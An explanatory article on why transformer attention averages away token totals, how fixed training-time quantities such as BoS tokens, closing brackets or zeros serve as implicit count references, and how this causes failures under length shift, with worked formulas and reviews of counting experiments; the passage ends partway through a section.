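# How transformers use fixed training-time quantities as implicit signals and fail under length shift

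## What does attention do with the number of tokens it reads?

A transformer is a neural network that reads its input as a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces, digits or image patches, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it. A transformer can accept inputs of many lengths, but its training data often covers only a narrow range, and in some experiments every training input has exactly the same length. A length shift is an increase or decrease in the number of tokens between training and use. Length generalization is correct performance at lengths absent from the training data.

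One reason transformers often fail under length shift is that they can come to rely on quantities that never varied in training, such as the total length of the input or the number of brackets in it. A network can treat such a quantity as part of the problem and answer correctly until it changes. This happens because attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, is surprisingly bad at registering how many tokens there are.

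### The attention operation

A transformer consists of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first is attention. For every token, the layer multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, which measures how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for the first token is the weighted sum of the value vectors. For token $i$, with queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$:

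$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because dot products grow large when $d$ is large, and they suspected that large scores would make the softmax's gradient very small. The sums over $j$ and $m$ both run over the tokens that token $i$ can attend to, so an extra token adds one term to the weighted sum and one to the denominator.

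A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then adds the token's old vector to the result, a step called the residual connection. The second part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. It contains bias terms, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input.

In some transformers, every token attends to every other token. Language models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero.

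Nothing in the formula refers to order. Designers therefore usually supply a positional encoding, some extra information about where each token stands. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, describe the main options:

- An absolute encoding adds to each token's first vector another vector that depends on its position. Vaswani and colleagues built these from sine and cosine waves, partly in the hope that they would extend to longer sequences. Other models learn them, and then have no vector for a position beyond the training range.
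- A rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens.
- ALiBi subtracts from the score a penalty that grows linearly with that distance.
- NoPE, short for "no positional encoding", adds nothing.

Many models also start the input with a beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token. It has no content of its own and occurs exactly once, however long the input is.

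### Averages keep proportions and lose totals

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so attention returns a weighted average of value vectors, and an average alone doesn't show how many vectors went into it. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018) describes this problem in networks that answer questions about images. A single cat in an image receives a weight of 1, while two copies of the same cat receive 0.5 each. The two copies have identical value vectors, so their weighted sum equals the vector for the single cat, and the later stages of the network get the same input in both cases.

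Adding more heads does not fix this, because each head also returns an average. Without the normalisation, ten cats would produce a vector ten times as long as one cat would. Zhang and colleagues considered removing it but advised against doing so. They argued that deep networks are very sensitive to the scale of their inputs and would have to learn that scaling all features together represents a number. They instead computed the count from the attention weights before the averaging.

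*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a whole transformer, not just a single attention step, can lose the total number of tokens, however many layers it has. Its example is the pair of strings "10" and "1100". Let the value vector of a 1 be (1, 0) and that of a 0 be (0, 1), and suppose first that all scores are equal. In "10" each token has weight 1/2, so the average is (1/2, 1/2). In "1100" each token has weight 1/4, and the average is again (1/2, 1/2). Summing the value vectors instead would give (1, 1) for "10" and (2, 2) for "1100".

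Even when the scores are unequal, the total weight on the 1s depends on the number of 1s, $n_1$, and the number of 0s, $n_0$, only through the ratio $n_1/n_0$. If a query weights each 1 three times as heavily as each 0, the 1 in "10" receives 3/(3 + 1) of the weight and the 1s in "1100" together receive 6/(6 + 2), which are both 3/4.

The rest of the layer does not recover the totals. The residual connection adds each token's own vector, and the feed-forward network processes each token separately, so after one layer all the ones still share one vector and all the zeros share another, in the same proportion as before. The same argument therefore applies to every later layer.

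*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) had already proved a more general result, called proportion invariance. Without positional encodings, a transformer of the kind the paper defines gives the same output for any two strings in which every symbol makes up the same fraction of the length. Any rule that divides positive weights by their sum, including softmax, has this effect. Attention of this kind keeps less information than a bag of words, which ignores order but still records the number of copies of each word. The common description of a transformer without positional encodings as a "bag of words" model therefore overstates what it keeps.

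The proportions that attention keeps can still be useful. Pérez and colleagues show that such a transformer can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, because the answer depends only on proportions. It cannot decide whether the number of a's is even, because "ab" and "aabb" have the same proportions but different answers.

### The assumptions behind the result

Barbero and colleagues' proof needs a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask, although the wording of their proposition, "without positional encodings and a causal attention mechanism", could be read to mean that the mask is present. The proof also needs the string to contain only the tokens whose proportions match, and the answer to come from a token's vector or from a further average, because a network that summed over its tokens would recover the count.

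The mask gives tokens of the same kind different contexts. With equal attention scores, the first layer gives the last 0 in "1100" the same average as the last 0 in "10", because each attends to as many ones as zeros. But the third token in "1100" attends to 1, 1 and 0, so its average is (2/3, 1/3), which no token in "10" has. If the second layer averages these results with equal weights, and we ignore the residual connection, the last token gets about (0.79, 0.21) in "1100" and (0.75, 0.25) in "10", so the two strings can be told apart. *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) proves that a transformer with a mask and no positional encoding can in principle carry out any computation.

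The mask alone does not give the model a token count, though. In the strings "1", "11" and "111", every value vector is the same, so every average returns that vector, at each position and in each layer, with or without the mask. Rotary encodings and ALiBi do not help either, because they change only the scores, not the value vectors. An absolute encoding does help, because it makes the value vectors differ between positions.

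Adding a single token of another kind also lets attention distinguish "10" from "1100". With a BoS token in front of each string and equal scores, the ones make up 1/3 of the first string and 2/5 of the second. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, notes that such a token lets a head that weights all tokens equally compute $1/(n+1)$ for an input of $n$ other tokens. Theorists often include one by default. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), for example, adds an end marker to the alphabet in its definition of a transformer.

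The proposition does not describe deployed language models, which have a causal mask, usually a positional encoding, and a prompt that contains other words. Barbero and colleagues use it only to isolate a difficulty in the softmax. They attribute the poor counting of Google's Gemini 1.5 in their tests to sensitivity to token order. A count does not depend on order, so a masked model with positional encodings would have to learn from data alone to ignore it.

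More recent evidence makes it doubtful that missing information is the main problem in such models. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) finds that the internal vectors of language models with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters encode the correct count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) above 0.99. The models still answered wrongly much of the time because the final matrix, which converts vectors into words, made little use of the directions that encoded the count. Rewriting the nine rows for digits in that matrix raised accuracy from at most 50% to between 60.7% and 100% on four tasks. A working transformer can therefore recover totals, but the proposition shows that it cannot get them from the average alone, so something else in the input or the architecture has to provide them.

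### A total needs a known amount to compare with

If attention gives only proportions, a model can get a count from it only by comparing the tokens of interest with something whose count is fixed. For example, if the tokens of interest outnumber a reference token three to one, and there are four reference tokens, then there are twelve tokens of interest. The BoS token is the obvious reference because there is one at every length.

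*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives an example of such a comparison outside counting tasks. An induction head is an attention head that looks for earlier occurrences of the current context and copies what came next. If it attends only to exact matches, its output is the same for one match as for ten that agree, because it averages over them. In the paper's construction, the head also gives some weight to the BoS token, which acts like a few imaginary extra observations (called pseudo-counts in statistics), so the number of matches affects the prediction. If the BoS token weighs as much as one match, a single match gets half of the attention and ten matches together get ten elevenths.

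Training data can contain fixed amounts other than the single BoS token, and nothing in ordinary training marks the BoS token as the right one to use. If every training input has four closing brackets, the network can use those brackets just as well. Any token whose total contribution to attention is constant, or nearly so, throughout training acts as a bias term, so it can be called a bias token whether it is a BoS token or a bracket. Suppose an input then has three brackets and nine tokens of interest. The ratio is three to one, the same as for twelve tokens and four brackets, so a network that learned to compare with four brackets answers twelve instead of nine. *Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of reliance inside small trained networks and uses the term spurious constants for quantities that never vary in the training data but are not fixed by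 the task. Which constants trained transformers pick up, and how much harm follows, is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a toy network and a large language model.

A training constant can also shape a network without serving as a signal. A head that learned to single out one token among twenty may score that token just high enough above the others for twenty. Among two thousand tokens, the same gap in scores leaves the relevant token with far less weight, an effect known as attention dilution. The head's weights are tuned to the training length, but no step of its computation compares anything with that length.

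The two cases lead to different predictions. If a network uses a constant as a signal, changing the number of reference tokens should shift the answer in a predictable direction, and often by a predictable amount, even if the total length stays the same. If the weights are merely tuned to that constant, there are no reference tokens to change, and the errors come from a mechanism operating outside the range it was trained for. Accuracy can fall at a new length in either case, so telling them apart requires examining what the heads attend to or testing inputs in which one count changes and the others stay fixed.

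## How can a fixed number of tokens do the work of a bias?

The attention formula has no bias term, but a group of tokens can act as one if their number stays fixed. A short calculation shows how and predicts the size of the error when the number changes.

Suppose a head attends to only two kinds of token. There are $n$ tokens for the network to count, all with the same score and the same value vector $v_1$, and $c$ bias tokens, which share another score and the value vector $v_0$. If $A$ and $B$ are the exponentials of the two scores, the weighted average is

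$$\text{output}=\frac{nA\,v_1+cB\,v_0}{nA+cB}$$

The term $nA\,v_1$ grows with $n$, while $cB\,v_0$ stays the same as long as $c$ does, so the bias tokens add a constant to the numerator. Without them, the output would be $v_1$ for one counted token and for fifty. The denominator also grows with $n$, so the output is not simply a sum plus a constant. Dividing the top and bottom by $cB$ gives

$$\text{output}=\frac{\frac{n}{c}\cdot\frac{A}{B}\,v_1+v_0}{\frac{n}{c}\cdot\frac{A}{B}+1}$$

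The trained weights fix $A/B$, so the output depends on $n$ and $c$ only through the ratio $n/c$. A head may also give some weight to tokens it should not count. If their value vectors are zero, these tokens enlarge the denominator and shorten the output vector, but its direction still depends only on $n/c$.

The rest of the network has to turn this vector into a number. One way is to give every possible answer $k$ its own entry in the value vectors and to choose the answer with the largest entry in the output. Let entry $k$ be $2k/A$ in $v_1$ and $-k^2/(c_{\text{train}}B)$ in $v_0$, where $c_{\text{train}}$ is the number of bias tokens in training. Entry $k$ of the output is then

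$$\text{score}_k=\frac{2kn-k^2\,c/c_{\text{train}}}{nA+cB}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on which one comes out highest. In training $c=c_{\text{train}}$, and the numerator becomes $2kn-k^2$, which equals $n^2-(n-k)^2$ and peaks at $k=n$. With $c_{\text{test}}$ bias tokens the peak moves to

$$k=n\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{test}}}$$

This error does not depend on the read-out. Eighteen counted tokens with three bias tokens produce exactly the same vector as 24 counted tokens with four, so any read-out that correctly returns 24 in training also returns 24 when the count is 18. The choice of read-out matters only when the predicted value is not a whole number or is above the largest count in training.

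### Three idealised cases

The counting task of Golkar and colleagues gives realistic values for $c$. Each training input has 512 tokens, mostly random zeros and ones, with four regions enclosed in square brackets, and the network has to count the ones in each region. The figures in the table below are calculated rather than measured. They assume a head that fits the formula exactly, and those for zeros ignore the eight brackets.

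| Bias tokens | Number in training | Number in the test | True count | Count returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets, one region removed | 4 | 3 | 18 | 24 |
| Zeros, length cut from 512 to 300 | about 256 | about 150 | 20 | about 34 |
| Zeros, length kept at 512 | about 256 | 256, give or take 11.3 | 20 | 20, give or take 0.9 |
| BoS token, any length or number of regions | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

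A network that uses the closing brackets fails when a region disappears but is unaffected by a change of length. A network that uses the zeros is hardly affected by the number of regions, but it overestimates every count on a shorter input because there are fewer zeros. Golkar and colleagues found trained networks of both kinds, and others that used the BoS token.

The zeros are also a poor reference during training, because their number varies between inputs even at constant length. With 512 independent draws, each a zero with probability one half, the number of zeros has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{512\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}\approx 11.3$, or 4.4% of the mean. Every count measured against the zeros therefore has a typical error of 4.4%. If the errors are normally distributed and the network rounds to the nearest whole number, it gets a count of 5 right about 98% of the time and a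 count of 20 only about 43% of the time. Training should therefore favour an exact reference, either the BoS token or the four brackets, over the zeros.

A bracket can still work as a reference. In a proof sketch, Golkar and colleagues let a head attend to everything inside a single region, including its brackets, and set the value vectors of the zeros and the closing bracket to zero. The count is then the ratio of the ones' contribution to the opening bracket's. A region has one opening bracket by definition, so this solution works for any number of regions. Problems arise when a head attends to the brackets of all the regions at once, because the task does not fix the number of regions.

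### How the BoS token can give a position

A token's position is also a count, namely the number of tokens up to and including it. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this fact to prove that the first layer of a causal transformer with no positional encoding can recover the position of every token. Their proof sets the weights by hand:

1. The embedding matrix, which gives each token its first vector, puts a 1 in the first entry for every token. In the second entry it puts a 1 for the BoS token and a 0 for all others. The third entry starts at 0.
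2. The key matrix copies the first entry, so all keys are identical. Whatever the query, every token gets the same score.
3. The causal mask lets the token at position $t$ attend to $t$ tokens, counting the BoS token as position 1. Softmax therefore gives each of them a weight of $1/t$.
4. The value matrix copies the second entry, so only the BoS token contributes, and the weighted sum is $1/t$.
5. The output matrix writes $1/t$ into the third entry, and the feed-forward network converts it into $t$.

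In the notation above, this is the case $A=B$ with one bias token and $t-1$ counted tokens. A second theorem shows that later layers can turn these positions into distances. If the query at position $t$ contains the numbers 1 and $-t$, and the key at position $i$ contains $i$ and 1, their dot product is $i-t$, so the score falls steadily with distance, much as it does under ALiBi.

The construction works only if the BoS token's value vector differs from the others. *StableMask* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) tested models on tasks that require absolute position but have the same token throughout the input. Models with only relative encodings did poorly, as expected when all the value vectors are equal.

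Kazemnejad and colleagues do not consider the need for a BoS token a practical problem, because prompts often start with an instruction, which can act as one. But an instruction usually has several tokens, and their number may also be constant across the training data. If five instruction tokens shared this role in training, their combined weight at position $t$ would be $5/t$. With a ten-token instruction it would be $10/t$, and the network would compute half the true position for every later token.

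### Position information in trained models

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) provided the best-known evidence that trained models contain position information without a positional encoding, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on English text. At the largest size, the model without an encoding reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned absolute positions and 12.51 for ALiBi.

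Haviv and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a token's position from its vector at each layer while the language model's weights stayed fixed. The probes did no better than chance at the first layer, but position information appeared within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probes were about as accurate as those trained on the model with learned positions. Their predictions were good near the start of the text and less precise further on. The gradual build-up suggests that the trained model was not simply carrying out the one-layer construction.

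A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token. The model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model uses word order, but not necessarily a count of preceding tokens, because shuffling changes both relative and absolute positions. Another experiment suggests that the information comes from the mask. A model with no mask, trained to fill in missing words, had a perplexity of 147 without positional encoding and about 4 with any of the three encodings. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the mask lets a model infer how many tokens precede each one. The $1/t$ construction is one way to do this.

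Another explanation needs no bias token. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point out that neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors become similar. Their argument assumes that the token vectors are nearly at right angles. If all attention weights are also equal, the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the averages at positions $j$ and $k$, with $j<k$, is $\sqrt{j/k}$. This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 but only 0.5 for positions 10 and 40. A later layer could in principle compute token order from these similarities.

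Zuo and colleagues checked for this pattern in small transformers trained to add, to reverse strings of digits, to find a digit's index and to recover a reordering. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one, which would happen about half the time by chance. After one layer, it happened at least 97% of the time in untrained networks and between 80% and 95% of the time in trained ones. In almost every layer, probes based on similarity also worked better than probes based on the variance of a vector's entries, which Chi and colleagues proposed in 2023 as the carrier of position.

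The pattern is present before any training, so it shows only that the information is available. Zuo and colleagues concede that neither similarity nor variance can fully explain how their networks reach perfect accuracy on tasks that depend on position. Their results also don't rule out the BoS account, since both effects come from averaging over a growing set of tokens and one network could use both. The difference between the accounts matters for length shift, because a network that relies on similarity has no anchor tokens whose number could change. Adding or removing anchor tokens while keeping the rest of the input fixed would help distinguish the two accounts.

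Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their trained models. The patterns of models without positional encoding most resembled those of models with T5's encoding, which adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on the distance between the tokens. They least resembled those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. This result also points to something other than a plain absolute counter. It does not rule out a $1/t$ signal in the first layer, because the construction in the second theorem computes distances from absolute positions, but it is not direct evidence for one.

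More direct evidence that the softmax denominator carries positional information comes from models with a positional encoding. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral language models, whose rotary encodings should convey only the distance between tokens. They measured how much the absolute positions of two tokens improve a prediction of the attention between them that already accounts for their distance. Then they removed the causal mask, so that every denominator had the same number of terms. For the first five tokens of a text, the effect of absolute position fell by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral.

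Ruscio and colleagues trace the remainder to the first token. That token can attend only to itself, and later heads read its vector. Their division into two parts is approximate because it assumes that the two effects add up, and because removing the mask from a model trained with one also changes its internal vectors. The whole effect is largely confined to the start of the text. It drops by a factor of about four after the first five tokens, halves again after the twelfth, and is small beyond the 25th. This signal indicates that a position is near the beginning, but it is of little use for telling position 500 from position 600.

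### Converting a share back into a count

The share $1/t$ has the same weakness. It drops by 0.5 between positions 1 and 2, but by only about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101, so a little noise can hide the difference between later positions. This may be why the probes of Haviv and colleagues became less accurate later in the text.

*TRA* (2025), which proposes a modified form of attention, attributes the failure of models without positional encoding on longer copying and induction tasks to this dilution of the anchor token's signal. It also reports that these models failed completely on a memory task, which it attributes to the task having several possible anchor tokens close together. Both explanations are inferences from the failures. Kazemnejad and colleagues had ranked the same kind of model first among five options over ten tasks, but in most of those tasks the maximum input length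 only doubled, from 20 in training to 40 in testing.

Even without noise, the network has to convert $1/t$ into $t$. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analyse this step for a task in which the network must count how often the last token occurs in the input. In their construction, CountAttend, the last token gives a high attention score $T$ to every copy of itself and a score of 0 to every other token. If there are $k$ copies, including the last token, each receives a weight of about $1/k$. Only the last token's value vector carries a marker, so the attention output contains about $1/k$, which the feed-forward network inverts. The marked token has the same role as the BoS token in the theorem. $T$ has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, because the small weights on non-matching tokens add up.

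The inversion needs the most hidden units. The graph of a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is made of straight pieces, and each hidden unit can add at most one bend. The graph has to pass through $(1,1)$, $(1/2,2)$, $(1/3,3)$ and so on. The line from count $k$ to count $k+1$ has a slope of $-k(k+1)$, which gives $-2$, $-6$, $-12$ and so on. Because every slope is different, a graph through all the points up to a maximum count $N$ needs a bend at each count in between, or $N-2$ bends.

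Yehudai and colleagues therefore state that the layer's width must grow in proportion to the maximum length. That rate depends on the required precision. If rounding can correct errors of up to half a count, one straight piece can cover several large counts, and the same geometry requires only about $\sqrt{N}$ pieces. In either case the layer must grow with $N$, so a layer of fixed size works only up to some $N$.

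Training does not fit the graph beyond the largest count it includes, so the last straight piece continues from there. Suppose the layer is exact up to 50. The line through the points for counts of 49 and 50 is $99-2450x$, where $x$ is the share. At a true count of 400 the share is 0.0025, and the layer returns about 93. Its output stays below 99 however long the input becomes. A BoS token removes the error from a changing reference, but it does not make the read-out valid for every count. The read-out with one entry per answer, described earlier, avoids the inversion but has no trained entry for counts larger than those in training. The theorem of Kazemnejad and colleagues has the same limit, since it assumes a feed-forward layer wide enough for the length in question.

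Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers to count in inputs of 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as the inputs were longer than those in training. This fits the analysis, but it does not show that the networks had learned CountAttend, because another of the paper's constructions can fail the same test. In that construction, a head weights all tokens equally and builds a histogram of the input. It works if the vectors have at least as many entries as there are different tokens.

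The paper writes this histogram as a sum, whereas softmax returns each token's share of the input. If every training input has 50 tokens, the network can build the missing factor of 50 into its weights, so the input length takes the place of $c$. With 400 tokens, it would then return an eighth of the true count. A network with another reference can make the same errors. When the length falls from 512 to 300, a network that relies on length would return about 34 for 20 ones, and so would one that compares the ones with the zeros. If the length stays at 512, only the second network's count is blurred, because the number of zeros still varies.

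## What did experiments on counting find inside trained networks?

The bracket-counting experiments of Golkar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that transformers use training constants as references. Their networks are small enough to trace an answer back to the tokens that produced it, and the traces differ between networks that perform equally well in training.

### The contextual counting task

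Each input is a string of zeros, ones and square brackets. The brackets enclose regions that do not overlap, and the network must return the number of ones in each region. For the string 0 1 [ 1 0 1 ] 1 0 [ 0 1 ] 1, the answers are 2 and 1. The task resembles scientific problems in which a network must find a region and then measure something inside it, such as the number of receptors of a certain type in one neuron.

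Golkar and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens and the number of regions at four so that they could change them later and see which solutions still worked.

The network's encoder reads the string and computes a vector for each token. Its decoder receives four prompt tokens, one for each region, and attends from them to the encoder's vectors. For each prompt token, the decoder returns a probability for every possible count. The encoder and decoder each consist of a single block with one attention head. For most of the analysis, the decoder had only the attention layer that reads the encoder's vectors, with no feed-forward network and no attention among the prompt tokens. This makes the score for each possible count a sum of contributions from the input tokens, so one can examine each contribution separately.

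Golkar and colleagues trained three networks for each configuration, each from a different random seed. They report the four regions of each network separately, because a network can learn to count in one region and fail in another. This gives 12 points per configuration. The points are not independent, because the four regions of a network share an encoder and an attention head.

The best networks almost always ranked the correct count first, and it was always among their five most probable answers.

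### How the best network counts

The network with a causal mask, a BoS token and no positional encoding did best in training and on both later tests. Without positional encoding, the attention scores in the first layer depend only on the types of the two tokens being compared, so a small table with one score for each pair of types completely describes the encoder's attention.

The table shows that each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. If it weights them equally, its attention output depends on the share that are opening brackets. A 1 in the first region follows one opening bracket and no closing bracket, a 1 in the second follows two and one, and so on. The share is therefore 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 in the four regions, which indicates which region a 1 is in. In the gaps between regions it is always 1/2, because every earlier region has been closed. When Golkar and colleagues plotted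 the vectors of the ones along their two main directions of variation, the regions appeared in separate places and the gaps all fell on a single point.

They also sketch a proof that one causal layer can tag any number of regions in this way. But the proof ignores limited precision, and the tags quickly get closer together as regions are added. The shares for the third and fourth regions differ by only 0.029, and a twentieth region would have a share of 0.513, close to the 0.5 of the gaps.

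The decoder then has to select one region. Its prompt token attends only to the BoS token and the 1s with the matching tag. If each tag were a single number, a dot product could favour only the highest or the lowest, so selecting a middle region requires tags that vary in more than one dimension. The trained decoder's keys vary this way, with the regions spread out and separate from the gaps.

For a region with $n$ ones, the output closely follows the formula

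$$f(n)=\text{softmax}\big(n\,a(1)\,v_{\text{eff}}(1)+a(\text{BoS})\,v_{\text{eff}}(\text{BoS})\big)$$

Here $a(1)$ and $a(\text{BoS})$ are the attention weights on a single 1 and on the BoS token. The vectors $v_{\text{eff}}$ are the two tokens' value vectors after the remaining linear layers, with one entry for each possible count. The entries for a 1 rise with the count, and those for the BoS token fall. More ones in the region give the rising entries more weight, which moves the peak of the sum to a higher count.

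This is the design of the hand-set read-out in the previous section, which used $2k$ for each counted token and $-k^2$ for the reference, apart from constant factors. The comparison helps to explain why, as Golkar and colleagues found, the trained network's peak widens as the count grows. In the hand-set version, a softmax over the scores gives a normal curve around $n$ with variance $(nA+cB)/2$. This curve also widens, because attention divides every score by a total that grows with $n$. Neighbouring counts then receive similar probabilities, so a small disturbance can put the wrong one first while the correct count stays among the top five.

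### Three reference tokens

The most accurate network with neither a BoS token nor a positional encoding had nearly the same encoder as the first network. But in its decoder, the prompt token attended to the ones in the region and to the closing brackets. The closing brackets had almost the same value curve as the BoS token in the first network. Every training input had four closing brackets, so they supplied the same constant.

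A third kind of network used the zeros, whose number is roughly constant only while the input length is.

Golkar and colleagues tested the trained networks on inputs of 300 tokens and, separately, on inputs with three regions. They chose to shorten the inputs instead of lengthening them because a shorter input is already a demanding test in this task, and because a network with learned absolute positions cannot process a longer one.

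| Reference token | Length 300 | Three regions | Published evidence for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoS token | accuracy stays high | accuracy stays high | attention weights, value curves, match with the formula |
| Closing brackets | accuracy stays high | falls to chance | attention weights, value curves |
| Zeros | falls to chance | accuracy stays high | a description of the mechanism, and the test results |

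The two networks failed on opposite tests, each only when the number of its own reference tokens changed. A network that was fragile to any change from its training conditions would probably have failed both. Unfamiliar positions and diluted attention are also unlikely explanations for the failures on shorter inputs, which contain no new positions and have fewer tokens to spread attention across.

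The encoder is also unlikely to cause the errors, at least in the two networks whose attention the paper shows. A region's tag depends only on the brackets up to that point, so the first three regions keep their tags when the input is shorter or the last region is missing. The change that causes the errors must therefore come in the decoder, where the prompt token attends to brackets across the whole input.

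The evidence that the network uses the zeros as a reference is weaker. Golkar and colleagues describe this solution briefly, and they plot attention weights and value curves only for the other two. They also report that all three solutions performed similarly in training. This is surprising if the zeros are the only reference, because by the calculation in the previous section, the varying number of zeros should make the network get a count of 20 right less than half the time.

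A network could avoid most of this noise by giving weight to ones outside the region as well as zeros. Together, zeros and ones fill all but a few of the 512 places, so their combined number is nearly constant. Such a network would behave like one that uses only zeros on both tests, so the tests cannot show whether the reference is the zeros or nearly the whole input. Changing the proportion of zeros while keeping the length at 512 would distinguish the two.

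### Do the errors follow the ratio?

According to the ratio formula, a network that relies on the closing brackets should predict 4/3 of the true count when there are three closing brackets, and one that relies on the zeros should predict about 1.7 times the true count at length 300. In a plot of predicted against true counts, the points should lie near straight lines with these slopes, at least until the predictions reach the largest count in training.

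Golkar and colleagues plot the predictions of one network of each kind under the original and changed conditions, and they trace the different failures to the different reference tokens. But they report no slope or average error and do not compare the predictions with a ratio, so the figure does not show whether the errors have the expected size.

The accuracies also don't show whether a network's counts are off by a constant factor. Multiplying by 4/3 turns 2 into 2.67 and 12 into 16, so after rounding only the counts 0 and 1 remain correct. With a factor of 1.7, only 0 does. A network that made exactly this kind of error would therefore score about as badly as one that guessed. Fitting a line to the plotted predictions would distinguish the two without any new training.

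The experiments show that two of the three networks have a visible reference token in the decoder, with a value curve of the right shape, and that each network fails on the test that changes the number of its reference tokens. The exact form of the error is predicted but not yet confirmed.

### The causal mask and the positional encodings

Networks with a causal mask did far better at contextual counting than networks without one, which failed to learn the task. The mask helped even though the task has no left-to-right structure, as a region's count does not depend on what comes before or after it.

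One reason is that the mask gives the network information about token order. Without a mask or a positional encoding, rearranging the input leaves the decoder's output unchanged, even though moving a 1 out of its brackets changes the correct answer. An absolute encoding can in principle provide the order instead. But Golkar and colleagues prove that using one to reproduce a causal attention pattern exactly requires vectors with at least as many entries as the input has tokens, because each token's key must be linearly independent of the others.

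They add that rotary encodings and ALiBi cannot replace the mask, because without it both depend only on distance and cannot tell an earlier token from a later one. This is true of ALiBi's penalty, but the claim is too strong for rotary encodings. The angle between a rotated query and key depends on the direction of the offset as well as its size, so a head can score a token three places back differently from one three places ahead. Unmasked rotary networks may therefore perform poorly because they are hard to train, rather than because they cannot do the task.

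Among the masked networks, those without a positional encoding reached the highest accuracy, but they also varied most between runs and often failed to converge. Rotary networks found good solutions more reliably, and the best of them used the same circuit as the best network without a positional encoding. Rotary encoding rotates different pairs of vector entries at different speeds. These networks relied mainly on the slowest pairs, which barely rotate over the length of the input, so the encoding had almost no effect.

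ALiBi showed the same tendency. Its results improved as Golkar and colleagues weakened the distance penalty, and with no penalty it would be identical to using no positional encoding. With a strong penalty, the single head attended only to nearby tokens and did no better than chance.

Networks with learned absolute positions did considerably worse, although these positions give a network more information. The best of these networks attended more to particular positions in the string, even though no position is special in the task, and tokens at different positions contributed differently to the answer. The result was a rough estimate of the count. This network depended on its training inputs in a different way, through many learned adjustments instead of one reference token.

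### Why does a training run settle on one reference?

A network given a BoS token may not use it. When Golkar and colleagues put a feed-forward network back into the decoder, the model they examined used the closing brackets instead of the BoS token. Its attention patterns otherwise resembled those of the simpler networks.

The numbers of BoS tokens (one) and closing brackets (four) are both exact constants in training, so a network can reach the same training accuracy using either. Which one it uses must depend on its starting weights and the course of training. More numerous tokens may have an advantage early on, because attention is nearly uniform before a network learns to focus it. At that stage, the closing brackets together get four times the weight of the BoS token, and the zeros get about 250 times as much as the BoS token. No experiment in the paper tests this idea.

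Golkar and colleagues do not explain why different training setups lead to different solutions, or how to make the general solution more likely. Three seeds per configuration are also too few to estimate reliably how common each solution is. Only a few of the networks that did well in training still did well at length 300, which suggests that training did not usually produce the general solution. Rotary networks handled three regions much better than networks without positions did, but this could be because the few successful runs happened to settle on different reference tokens.

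### Other networks that learned to count

Independent experiments on simpler tasks support parts of this account. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) covers the case of a network with no reference at all. Chang and Bisk trained small transformers to output a running count (1, 2, 3 and so on) over strings that repeat a single letter, and every training string had the same length. On strings of up to 50 letters, the range used in training, networks with rotary positional encodings or none scored 2%, or one correct answer in 50, which is what a network would score by giving the same answer at every position.

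This is the expected result of averaging identical value vectors. Models with encodings that change the token vectors themselves scored 100% on the same strings. Adding a BoS token also fixed the failure within the training range but helped less on longer strings.

In the basic version of the task, every network scored 0% on strings of 51 to 100 letters. A hidden constant need not be the cause, since training had never required an answer above 50. When Chang and Bisk added a second letter that the networks learned to count up to 100, accuracy on the longer strings of the first letter rose to between 69% and 100% in networks with two or four layers, depending on the encoding. Networks can therefore fail on larger counts partly because they were never trained to give those answers.

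In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied how the BoS token can carry a count. They trained one-layer networks, with no mask or positional encoding, to report how often each token in a string occurs in that string. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. In the main experiments, every string had ten tokens from an alphabet of 32.

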